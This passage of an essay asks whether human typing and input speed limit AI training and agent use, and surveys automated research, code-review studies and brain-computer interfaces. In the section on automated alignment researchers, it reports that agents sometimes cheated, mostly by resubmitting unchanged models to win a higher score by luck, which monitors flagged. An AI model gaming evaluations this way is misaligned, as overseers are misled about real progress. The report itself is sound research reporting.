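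Morris and colleagues tested this by letting training change only a few of the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. By adjusting 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with about 7.6 billion parameters from 76 to 91 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. Training the model to imitate worked solutions with the same 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. The size of the gain is uncertain because another table in the paper lists the untrained model's score on the same problems as 88.2 per cent. They also acknowledge that this family of models may have been pre-trained on similar examples.

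Twenty-six bytes can't contain a course in arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model beforehand. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord, generalises the point. It argues that pre-training supplies a great deal of information about everything, while rewards supply very little information, but about exactly what developers want. Rewards can therefore make a large difference quickly, but only to a model that is already close to succeeding. They could not teach a model language from scratch.

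Ord anticipated some of this, warning that his figures are ceilings on what a model could learn and that one bit of information about success may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a hasty online comment. He suspects the drawback is narrowness, with models improving at what developers train them on and much less elsewhere. If he's right, wider ability will still need broad human material, which is the best reason in this debate to think people could remain a limit.

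Programs can also give more than one bit of feedback. When code crashes, the error message often identifies the line and the kind of mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show a model its own failed attempt along with the error message. They compare the probability the model gives each token in the attempt with and without the message, and train it to avoid the tokens that the message made less likely. On a set of competitive programming problems, this method reached the standard method's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts, and finished at 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for the standard method.

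People can give feedback in words too. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a model's code lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." That is about 16 bits by the one-bit-per-character rule, and it tells the model what to change, which "wrong" alone would not. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) likewise gives theoretical reasons why a model would learn more when it also has to predict written critiques. Human input speed matters a little, since someone who comments quickly can teach more than someone who only clicks. But the person has to find the fault before commenting, which could take hours in a long proof or a large program.

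### An experiment in automated post-training

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested how much researchers' own ideas add to post-training. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated alignment researchers, agents that look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. The team chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests).

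For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and wrote it up before seeing its results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests and rejected any method that significantly damaged its general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test hidden altogether. They also could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

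The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues decline to treat the contest as a direct comparison because the researchers submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap and people closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six proposals, and the best of them came much closer to the agents' score.

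In 30 further runs, a fairer test of human guidance, the agents started from a researcher's idea. They did about as well as agents in 30 runs that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same human literature, so the result suggests only that one more idea from an experienced person added little to what people had already published.

Typing speed can hardly have held the researchers back, since an average typist would need 40 minutes of the eight hours to type a 2,000-word proposal.

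The experiment also shows that a useful training set can be small. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best set had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the early version to 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and full training has to address far more than ten failures. Anthropic's claim that the small set was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure therefore compares two jobs of very different scope.

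The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, most often because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by luck. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that existing tests can measure, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, with "Well-characterized" in place of "Reliably", describes the result better.

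People chose the failures and supplied the tests for them, which made the rest possible. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary on the study, concludes that the tests are now the bottleneck. The study puts an agent's cost at about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, but the commentary notes that the $4 excludes the processors that did the training.

### Where people remain the source

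For many things people want from machines, nobody can write a program that checks the result. Only mourners can say whether a eulogy is moving, and only a town's residents can say what they would like built on an empty site. An AI system that answers for them is guessing from what other people have said. Tastes and values also differ from person to person and change over time, so old text can't settle these questions permanently.

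A faster keyboard would not help people describe tacit skills. A potter, for example, may know how hard to press without being able to put it into words. Cameras and motion sensors can record some of what the hands do, and an implant that read the brain's commands to the muscles might one day record more. Bandwidth would matter more for this kind of recording than it does for typing, as with steering a robotic arm.

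Research often lacks an automatic check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that making AI safe involves important tasks with no clear criterion of success, many of them hard for people to supervise. Automated research on these tasks could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is safe. Human judgement is indispensable here, but the danger is that people judge wrongly, and entering the same judgement faster would not reduce that danger.

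The laboratories' spending on training data shows that they still need people. There are no good statistics, but *Feeding the machine*, a feature from December 2025, reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that companies spent over $10 billion on this data that year, with about five companies accounting for the vast majority. It attributes most recent improvements to new training techniques that use smaller datasets, tailor-made by experts in fields such as programming and finance. *Surge AI*, Contrary Research's profile of one supplier, describes the same shift from bulk labelling to post-training, and says that human data work has changed at each stage "but never disappeared".

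Laboratories can't be paying experts for the volume of data they produce. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, $10 billion would pay for about 67 million hours. If the experts typed at 10 bits per second for all of that time, they would produce 300 gigabytes, about 2 per cent of the information in DeepSeek's corpus. In practice they would produce far less, because much of the work laboratories hire them for is slow. *Mercor*, Kim's 2026 profile of another supplier, lists evaluating outputs, writing preference data, trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and building environments in which agents can practise.

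An environment is the most telling of these purchases, because people build it once and agents can then practise in it millions of times. An accountant might, for example, help to build a realistic set of books, with a check on whether an agent has balanced them. According to the essay that answers Ord, developers still have no general way for models to explore unfamiliar tasks, and they seem to plan either to cover economically valuable work with human data or to provide enough examples of people exploring for models to learn how. That could keep experts in demand for years.

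Laboratories pay extra for knowledge of finance or programming rather than for fast typing or talking, which suggests that slow input isn't what holds training back. Kim reports that traditional recruiters take months to find such specialists. Expert time is expensive enough to make dictation software worthwhile, but the software would save only minutes, when finding the right person takes months and that person then needs hours to reach a judgement.

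## Whether input speed limits how fast people can direct machines

A developer can train a model on text that people typed years ago, but a new task usually needs a new instruction from someone. Slow typing is therefore more likely to matter when people direct models than when they train them.

According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI Codex head says human typing speed is a bottleneck for AGI* (2025), Alexander Embiricos said on Lenny's Podcast in December 2025 that the "current underappreciated limiting factor" on the way to AGI is human typing speed, or the speed at which people can multitask while writing prompts (instructions to an AI system). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly the same as strong AI.

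Multitasking also limits how fast people can direct machines, and a faster keyboard would not help with it. Someone with five agents running has to remember what each one is doing, notice which has stopped and decide what it should do next.

Embiricos also named checking as a limit. He said an agent could watch everything a person does, but if it doesn't validate its own work, "you're still bottlenecked on, like, can you go review all that code?" The podcast's page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Why humans are AI’s biggest bottleneck (and what’s coming in 2026)*, lists among the episode's topics that typing speed is the real bottleneck to AGI-level productivity and that the bottleneck is shifting from building software to reviewing what AI has built. In Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the episode, the current bottleneck in software development is checking code, not writing it.

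He wants to relieve people of both writing prompts and validating AI-generated work, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI exec says your typing speed is the main bottleneck to AGI*. He agrees with Musk that human input is too slow, but he looks to better agents for the solution rather than to Musk's higher-bandwidth connection between people and machines.

Buteau, in *Lessons from Alex Embiricos*, makes the more modest claim that slow prompt-writing limits how often people can benefit from AI. That seems right for small jobs. A 50-word prompt takes an average typist about a minute, which is enough to put someone off delegating a job they could do themselves in three minutes. If prompts took no time, people might delegate many more such jobs, though each would save them only a minute or two.

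### What it costs to direct an agent

For larger jobs, the importance of typing depends on what else the person has to do. Leverage makes the comparison exact. The measure comes from Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, a theoretical preprint that reports no measurements:

L = H / (t_planning + Σ t_interrupt + t_review)

H is the time a person would have needed to do the agent's work. Planning time covers everything the person does before the agent starts, including working out what to ask for. The middle term is the total time spent on interruptions, when the agent needs an answer or a correction. Review time is what the person spends checking the result. Better models mostly raise H, and better ways of working mostly shorten the three times in the denominator, though a more capable model also asks fewer questions.

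Information flows both ways in each of these exchanges. If an exchange involves I bits, and a share α of them goes from the person to the agent, it takes

t = αI/ρ_in + (1 − α)I/ρ_out

where ρ_in is the rate at which the person can inform the agent and ρ_out the rate at which the agent can inform the person. Loosmore puts the ceiling on ρ_in near 20 bits per second, the speed of speech on a generous count. He sees much more room to raise ρ_out, because an agent can draw a diagram instead of writing a report. When people already know what they want, α is high in planning. It is low in review, where most of the information comes from the agent. Dictation should therefore shorten planning and do little for review.

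Loosmore also argues that every task requires a certain amount of information, and that the person can choose only when to supply it. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hotel but doesn't mention that one of the guests uses a wheelchair. They will have to answer a question about it later, or find the mistake when they check the booking. A shorter prompt saves time only if it leaves out something the agent already knows or can find out.

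As agents improve and learn more about the people they work for, Loosmore expects interruptions and review to shrink towards nothing. Agents would have less to ask, and automated tests or other agents would do the checking. Planning can't disappear in the same way, because each task contains something new that no memory could supply. That sets a ceiling on leverage for a single task:

L_max = H × ρ_max / I_novel

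Here ρ_max is the person's maximum input rate and I_novel is the task's new information, in bits. For a given task, only a higher input rate raises this ceiling. This makes the formula the best theoretical support for the claim that typing matters. But the ceiling applies only once people have stopped checking the work. Loosmore also assumes that the task succeeds and leaves failure as an open problem.

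### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an agent does a task that would take a person eight hours. The person directing it spends 20 minutes on planning, including 10 minutes entering text, then 10 minutes on interruptions and 60 on review. Leverage is the 480 minutes the task would have taken divided by the 90 minutes spent directing the agent, or 5.3.

| What changes | Human time (minutes) | Leverage |
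|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 5.3 |
| The person dictates, three times as fast as typing | 83 | 5.8 |
| Text entry becomes instant | 80 | 6.0 |
| Review takes half as long | 60 | 8.0 |
| Interruptions and review disappear | 20 | 24 |
| They disappear and text entry becomes instant | 10 | 48 |
| Only text entry remains | 10 | 48 |
| Only text entry remains, three times as fast | 3.3 | 144 |

As long as review takes an hour, a perfect interface raises leverage by about an eighth, and dictation software already provides most of that gain. The result doesn't depend much on how the interruption time is spent. If half of it were also typing, instant entry would raise leverage to 6.4, still well below what halving review time would achieve.

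If entering text is the only step that takes a person's time, leverage rises in proportion to input speed, so someone who could enter instructions a hundred times faster could direct a hundred times as much work. The claim about typing holds only in this case, which requires both thinking and review to take no time. If the person still needs ten minutes to decide what to ask for, leverage can't exceed 48, whatever the interface.

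Loosmore's ceiling for the task is much higher. Ten minutes of typing at the average speed produces about 510 words, or 2,550 bits. If all of this information is new to the agent, the ceiling is 28,800 seconds × 20 bits per second ÷ 2,550 bits, or about 226. To reach it, the person would have to give the whole instruction without pausing to think, then accept the result without looking at it.

Loosmore has proposed, but not run, an experiment to test the underlying theory. The same people would direct agents on matched tasks, once with voice input and once with a denser display of the agent's results. If he's right, voice input will save more time in planning and the display will save more in review. If each saves about the same proportion of time in every phase, he's wrong.

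### When software does the typing

Before agents became common, programmers were sceptical that typing speed limited their work. Janert (2024), in the one-sentence blog post *Typing Speed*, wrote that he had never seen a software project limited by the programmers' typing. Tools that do much of the typing have since made it possible to check this claim.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The most relevant tool, autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of lines developers wrote by 228 per cent. But commits, which are bundles of related changes recorded together, rose by only 36 per cent, and releases, the packaged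 versions of a program, rose by 10 per cent.

So a tool that more than tripled the rate at which developers entered code increased the number of releases by a tenth. Autocomplete also suggests what to write, so faster typing alone would presumably have increased releases by less.

Agents produced a bigger increase in code, but the gains again shrank between writing code and releasing it. Developers using both autocomplete and agents wrote 17.3 times as many lines, made 2.8 times as many commits, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and made 1.3 times as many releases.

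Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing or deciding what to ship. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can stand in for the other. If σ is high, plentiful code can make up for a shortage of reviewers. If σ is zero, extra code is useless without extra reviewing. They estimate it at 0.25. For any σ below 1, even an unlimited supply from one stage can multiply the next stage's output by no more than

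(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which the later stage's output initially grows when its supply grows by one per cent. At σ = 0.25 the exponent is −1/3. If θ is 0.5, infinite code would therefore raise the next stage's output by 26 per cent. If θ is 0.9, it would slightly more than double it.

The calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed, although developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. The estimate of 0.25 also comes from fitting the model to the same pattern it is used to explain, so it can't show that human effort is the cause. Some of the extra lines may be padding. Users may be another limit. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people need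 more time to find them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, and merging it means accepting the changes. The firm paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, and by April 2026 it was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

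The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of this rise came from company-wide changes. After adjusting for them, He and colleagues estimate that AI increased pull requests per developer by a factor of 1.46. They consider the exact figure uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

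The increase doesn't seem to come from cutting the same work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase.

Typing speed is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the gain came gradually. A developer's output rose by only about 12 per cent when they first used AI, and took roughly nine months of use to double. An agent's typing speed doesn't increase over that time, so something else must have improved. The developers may have got better at delegating, or the models at the work. He and colleagues could not separate the effects of the three models released during the study from the effects of growing use.

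The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers acted as reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

People also still have to step in while agents work. Over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how much time the interventions took. A one-line correction would barely affect leverage, but an hour spent working out why the agent went wrong would reduce it a lot.

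### Approving without reading

Review takes up people's time only if they do it, and people did less of it at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 per cent to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 per cent to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. AI reviewers filled the gap, with their coverage rising from about 19 per cent to 84 per cent.

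Reviewers elsewhere seem to be doing the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, although weighting the results by contributor removes the gap. For the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

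*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI in open-source projects close without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code pass faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers focused on where mistakes were most likely.

Less human review did not obviously make the company's software worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

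By the end of the study, nearly a third of the company's pull requests had no human review, and the company merged most of them with no visible harm. This fits poorly with Demirer and colleagues' model, which treats AI output as worthless until a person has reviewed it. Either many of the earlier reviews had been unnecessary, or the damage is slow to appear. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu favours the first explanation, reporting that a workflow with heavy testing and no review produced much higher quality than any review-based workflow Luu had seen or heard of.

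Programmers have an advantage here because they can run code to see whether it works. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, Willison notes that coding agents now do this testing themselves, and asks how many other fields would allow it. Lawyers have no equivalent, and he points to a database that had reached 1,228 cases of AI making things up. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, expects the same difficulty across office work. Hua argues that as AI makes text easier to produce, the main constraint moves from writing to evaluating. The paper presents this as a thesis and specifies findings that would weaken it, with dates from 2028 to 2035.

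If testing replaces review, the case for faster input gets stronger. In the worked example, text entry takes a ninth of the person's time at first, but half of it once interruptions and review are gone. An interface that seems pointless today could then double what someone gets done. But it would have to compete with ways of avoiding the need to give instructions at all.

### Giving fewer instructions

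The simplest is to reuse an instruction. If an agent runs a prompt a hundred times, 20 minutes of planning works out to 12 seconds per run. Loosmore therefore measures leverage over a period as well as for a single task, dividing all the work that agents replaced by all the hours the person spent. Leverage over a period can exceed the ceiling for any one task, though somebody must still update the instructions when circumstances change.

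Some programmers now build systems to do the prompting. Osmani's *Own the Outer Loop* describes a cycle in which an agent investigates a problem, makes a change, tests it and repeats until an independent check shows that the work is finished. People make the decisions at the edges of the process. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes a more extreme version at the company StrongDM, where agents work from written specifications and test scenarios, and nobody reviews the code. The slide describing it is titled "why software factories fail", so the approach has its critics.

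Engineers can also write down their standards once for every agent to follow, instead of repeating the same correction in every prompt. In the talk *Harness Engineering*, OpenAI engineer Lopopolo (2026) recommends documentation, built-in restrictions and automated reviewers that steer agents towards good work.

Shared memory shortens the instructions people still have to give. Just as two people can come to call a complicated figure "the ice skater", someone can ask an agent for a report "like last month's" if it remembers that report. According to Video Highlight, Embiricos wants Codex to remember tasks that a team performs often. Loosmore predicts that good memory will raise the information rate in the field where the agent acquired that memory, but not in unrelated fields. If so, a shared shorthand for bookkeeping would not help with planning a garden.

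An agent can also start work without a prompt. Luu built a process that takes a customer's support message and produces a pull request to fix the problem. The customer had to type the message anyway, and no engineer has to type anything to produce the fix. A person still reviews each fix, and Luu reports no known cases of the process "fixing" something that was not a fault.

Video Highlight describes a similar use of Goose, an agent at the payments company Block. One engineer there has it observe meetings and then send emails or draft messages without being asked. The difficulty is making sure its actions are appropriate. An unwanted email that nobody had to request could still take a lot of effort to put right, so unprompted work can shift effort from planning to review.

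Sometimes the instruction already exists in another form. A programmer who ports an app, which means rewriting it for another kind of device or in another language, can use the old version to specify the new one. When OpenAI's engineers built the Android version of the video app Sora, they had Codex analyse the iPhone version and plan the work, and the app was ready for employees to test in 18 days. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, needed only one supervising engineer. Ports like these combine a large H with a small I_novel, so they can show very high leverage without anyone typing quickly. They are a poor guide to projects that have no earlier version to copy.

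People who do speak their instructions run into other limits. In another 2026 talk, published by AI Engineer, Zach Proser of the software company WorkOS discusses directing several agents at once, mainly by voice. He imagines that agents could fix 150 bugs a day if they had enough context and reliable ways to check their work. He says the obstacle would be overseeing the quality of it all and still being fit for a full day's work the next morning. Proser has already replaced much of his typing with speech, and he still runs out of attention.

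Fast input should help most with a large, one-off task that depends on things only the person knows. A family that wants an agent to design its house has to explain how its members live, what they dislike about their present home and what they can afford. No earlier project contains this information. A thorough account might run to 10,000 words, which would take more than three hours to type and about one hour to speak. An interface faster than speech could save at most that hour, and the family would probably need several evenings to agree on what it wanted.

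## What faster interfaces can do so far

Nobody has yet shown an interface that lets a person produce words faster than speech does. The best-tested speech implant produces about 56 words a minute, roughly a third of a comfortable speaking rate. That is a huge gain for its user, a man who has almost no intelligible speech, but whether the technology could ever help someone who talks normally depends partly on where in the brain it picks up the signal.

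### From electrodes to words

When a person tries to speak, the motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface, sends commands to the muscles of the face and throat. Paralysis stops the commands before they reach the muscles, but the motor cortex can often still produce them, and an implant can record them there.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The electrodes sample the brain's electrical activity 30,000 times a second. Software reduces this to two measures per electrode: how often nearby neurons fire and how strong the signal is.

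The decoder, a neural network, uses these measures to estimate every 80 milliseconds which of 39 English speech sounds the man is trying to make, if any. A language model then searches for the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The sounds alone might fit "four candles" or "fork handles", and the model uses the rest of the sentence to estimate which is more likely.

The 256 electrodes take about 7.7 million samples a second, and the system recovers fewer than five bits of intended message from them. This is an extreme case of the gap Jiang describes between what a device records and what its user means to express.

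The speaker has already chosen the words by the time the commands reach the motor cortex. An implant there can bypass the channel limit of weak or paralysed muscles, but it can't speed up the choice of words. Reading inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, might get a little closer to that choice. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), describes a problem with testing this. Researchers usually have to cue the words they want someone to imagine, and must then show that the decoder is reading the imagined word and not the brain's response to the cue.

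### What people have done with implants

BrainGate, a long-running American clinical trial, has tested both typing and speech. In the typing study, two people with paralysed limbs tried to move their fingers as if on an ordinary keyboard. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that one participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. At one bit per character, that is 1.8 bits per second. According to Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026), 110 characters a minute is 81 per cent of the speed of an able-bodied person typing on a smartphone, but the other participant reached only 47.

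According to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, people with earlier implants reached about 40 characters a minute by picking out letters with a cursor, and a man with a later implant reached 90 by imagining writing by hand.

The speech implant is faster. Its user, whom the newsletter The Compute Optimist names as Casey Harrell, produced 1.96 million words with it at an average of 56 a minute, or 4.7 bits per second. He had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, mostly without researchers present, and kept a full-time job.

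This speed and the study's other headline figure, 99.2 per cent of words correct, come from different tasks, though reports often put them side by side. Accuracy was over 99 per cent when Harrell tried to say aloud sentences shown on a screen, at an average of 30.6 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, he went faster and accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent. In his own conversations at home, he rated 53 per cent of sentences completely correct as first decoded, corrected another 13 per cent himself, and marked 26 per cent as mostly right. He rated strictly, withholding the top rating for even a single wrong plural.

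| Method | Words a minute | Bits per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 | – |
| Typing implant, slower participant | 9 | 0.8 | – |
| Typing implant, faster participant | 22 | 1.8 | 98.4% of words |
| Speech implant, copying aloud | 30.6 | 2.6 | over 99% of words |
| Speech implant, copying silently | 49.7 | 4.1 | 96.5% of words |
| Volunteers typing on ordinary keyboards | 51 | 4.3 | – |
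| Speech implant, conversation at home | 56 | 4.7 | 53% of sentences fully correct |
| Comfortable speech | 160 | 13 | – |

All the rates in bits are based on one bit per character, with no deduction for errors. Harrell's speed of 56 words a minute would have seemed fanciful a few years ago, and it is slightly above the average for the 168,000 volunteers who typed with their hands. Most people can still enter text much faster by talking to a phone. Two teams reported faster implants in 2023, at 62 and 78 words a minute, but both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong. Card and colleagues say implants need more work before they match the consistency and accuracy of healthy speech.

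Harrell's speed at home rose from about 30 words a minute to over 50 as he switched from trying to make sounds to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring. So the effort of moving his body had been slowing him down, even with electrodes in his brain. That is compatible with Zheng and Meister's prediction about Musk, who can speak normally.

His records also show roughly how often speed matters over a day. At 56 words a minute, 1.96 million words take about 580 hours, or 15 per cent of the time the system was running. The rest of the time, he was listening, using his computer, or doing something else. Doubling his speed would have saved him up to 290 hours, a worthwhile saving, but it would not have affected most of his time with the system.

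An implant isn't always better than an eye tracker for controlling a cursor. Harrell could select small squares on a screen at 2.9 bits per second with the implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker. When Card and colleagues made the squares larger, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 for the implant.

Text also leaves out tone of voice, which a separate 2025 study with Harrell tried to restore. The Compute Optimist reports that the system turned his brain signals into a synthetic voice within 10 milliseconds and reproduced the rising pitch of a question 90.5 per cent of the time. Listeners who transcribed the voice got a median of 44 per cent of the words wrong. That was much better than the 96 per cent for his unaided speech, but poor compared with a phone call.

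### Reading without surgery

Few healthy people would accept brain surgery just to write messages faster, so a networked humanity would probably need a device that works from outside the skull. Meta has the strongest published results of this kind. Its first system, Brain2Qwerty, decoded sentences from the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) reports that the system got 32 per cent of characters wrong with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 67 per cent wrong with electroencephalography (EEG), a cheaper method that uses electrodes on the scalp.

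The second version appeared in June 2026. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The system got 39 per cent of words wrong on average. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports a 22 per cent error rate for the best participant and says the system can decode in real time. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* says it cannot do so yet.

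Brain2Qwerty's volunteers typed on a real keyboard, and most of the useful signal came from the part of the brain that moves the fingers. For a healthy person, the system therefore records typing much less accurately than the keyboard does. If someone in the scanner typed 51 words a minute, Brain2Qwerty would recover about 31 of them, while the keyboard would record them all. The system is meant to help people who can't type, but the experiments have not yet included any of them.

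Some of the words it does produce come from the language model. To choose a sentence, a system of this kind in effect weighs two things:

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right is how well the sentence explains the brain recording, and the second is how likely anyone would be to write that sentence at all. When the recording is clear, only a few sentences fit it, so the first factor determines the choice. Thousands of sentences fit a noisy recording about equally well, so the system picks one that is common and grammatical. For example, The Decoder reports that the worst-performing participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road" and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs".

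Without any language model, the second version of Brain2Qwerty got 55 per cent of words and 28 per cent of characters wrong. A simple model of which letters tend to follow which cut those errors to 43 and 26 per cent. The large language model reduced word errors further, to 39 per cent, but raised character errors to 31 per cent. More words were therefore right, but the wrong ones were further from what the person had typed.

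For someone using such a device, a fluent mistake is worse than a garbled one, because a reader can see that "crs are nt alowed" needs correcting but may miss an error in a normal-looking sentence. Guessing also makes speed hard to judge, because a system can produce text faster by guessing more of it.

A better language model can't make up for a weak signal. Madishetty (2026), in *Myovox*, found this with a different source of data, 31 sensors that pick up electrical activity in the muscles of the face. Even with a language model choosing among candidate sentences, the error rate stopped falling at 18.5 per cent of words, because the correct words were often missing from the candidates. He used recordings of one healthy person speaking aloud. An earlier system he describes, MONA LISA, had an error rate of 12.2 per cent on silently mouthed words, also with one speaker. Sensors like these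 could let people dictate on a train without disturbing anyone, which may be the most useful near-term interface for healthy users. They would still have to mouth each word, so they would go no faster than speech.

More training data may make Brain2Qwerty more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose by a similar amount each time they doubled the training data, with no sign of levelling off. *Text Without Typing* reports that its first stage got about 50 per cent of characters wrong after 20 hours of recordings and about 25 per cent after 90. MEG scanners are another obstacle, though Meta's researchers hope to use portable sensors that work at room temperature.

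### Links between brains

The case for a networked humanity requires fast links between people as well as from people to machines. Experiments with person-to-person links are much more primitive.

The best known is *BrainNet*, published in 2019, in which three people played a game like Tetris. Two senders could see the whole screen and decided whether a falling block should be rotated. The third person, the receiver, controlled the block but couldn't see where it had to fit. Each sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and EEG detected the matching rhythm in the sender's brain. A computer sent the answer over the internet to a magnetic coil held against the back of the receiver's head. The coil stimulated the visual cortex strongly enough to make the receiver see a flash only if the answer was yes. The receiver then used another pair of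 lights to choose whether to rotate the block, and the senders had one chance to correct a mistake.

Five groups of three people made the right decision 81 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. If both answers are equally likely and errors equally common in each direction, a yes-or-no decision with that accuracy conveys

1 − H(0.8125) ≈ 0.3 bits

where H is the same function that gives the information in a pass-or-fail result. Even if the players had finished a round every second, which this equipment could not do, they would have passed on 0.3 bits per second, about a fortieth of the rate of speech. A sender who called out "rotate" would have done better.

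*BrainNet* shows that a message can travel between brains without passing through the sender's muscles or the receiver's eyes and ears. The computer detected which light the sender was looking at, not a thought about a block, and everyone had agreed beforehand what each light and flash meant. According to Scientific American, the researchers claimed they could link an essentially unlimited number of people this way. Adding people would add votes, but each link would carry as little information as before.

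Animal experiments have used implants, which give a better signal. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* describes a link between two rats on different continents and several experiments in which monkeys shared control of a virtual arm. In one, a computer added the signals from two monkeys, which cancelled some of the noise. In another, one monkey moved the arm from side to side and the other moved it up and down, and each made fewer errors than when it controlled both directions. The computer combined the monkeys' signals, so neither animal had to make sense of the other's.

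Newer human studies have not advanced direct communication between brains much. In a trial reported in 2025, a paralysed man with a brain implant moved a partially paralysed woman's hand and felt what she touched, but the link ran between his brain and her hand, not between their brains. *Mine or Yours?* (October 2026) still described the signals passed between human brains as simple and mostly binary, and deeper connections as proposals.

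### Why brains cannot simply share thoughts

Higher bandwidth alone would not let people exchange thoughts directly. Two computers can exchange a photograph because both store it in the same format, but brains have no common format for thoughts. The neurons that become active when someone thinks of their grandmother's kitchen depend on how that person's brain developed and on all their experiences since. Another person has no matching set of neurons, so reproducing the pattern in their brain would produce meaningless activity, or perhaps a flash of light.

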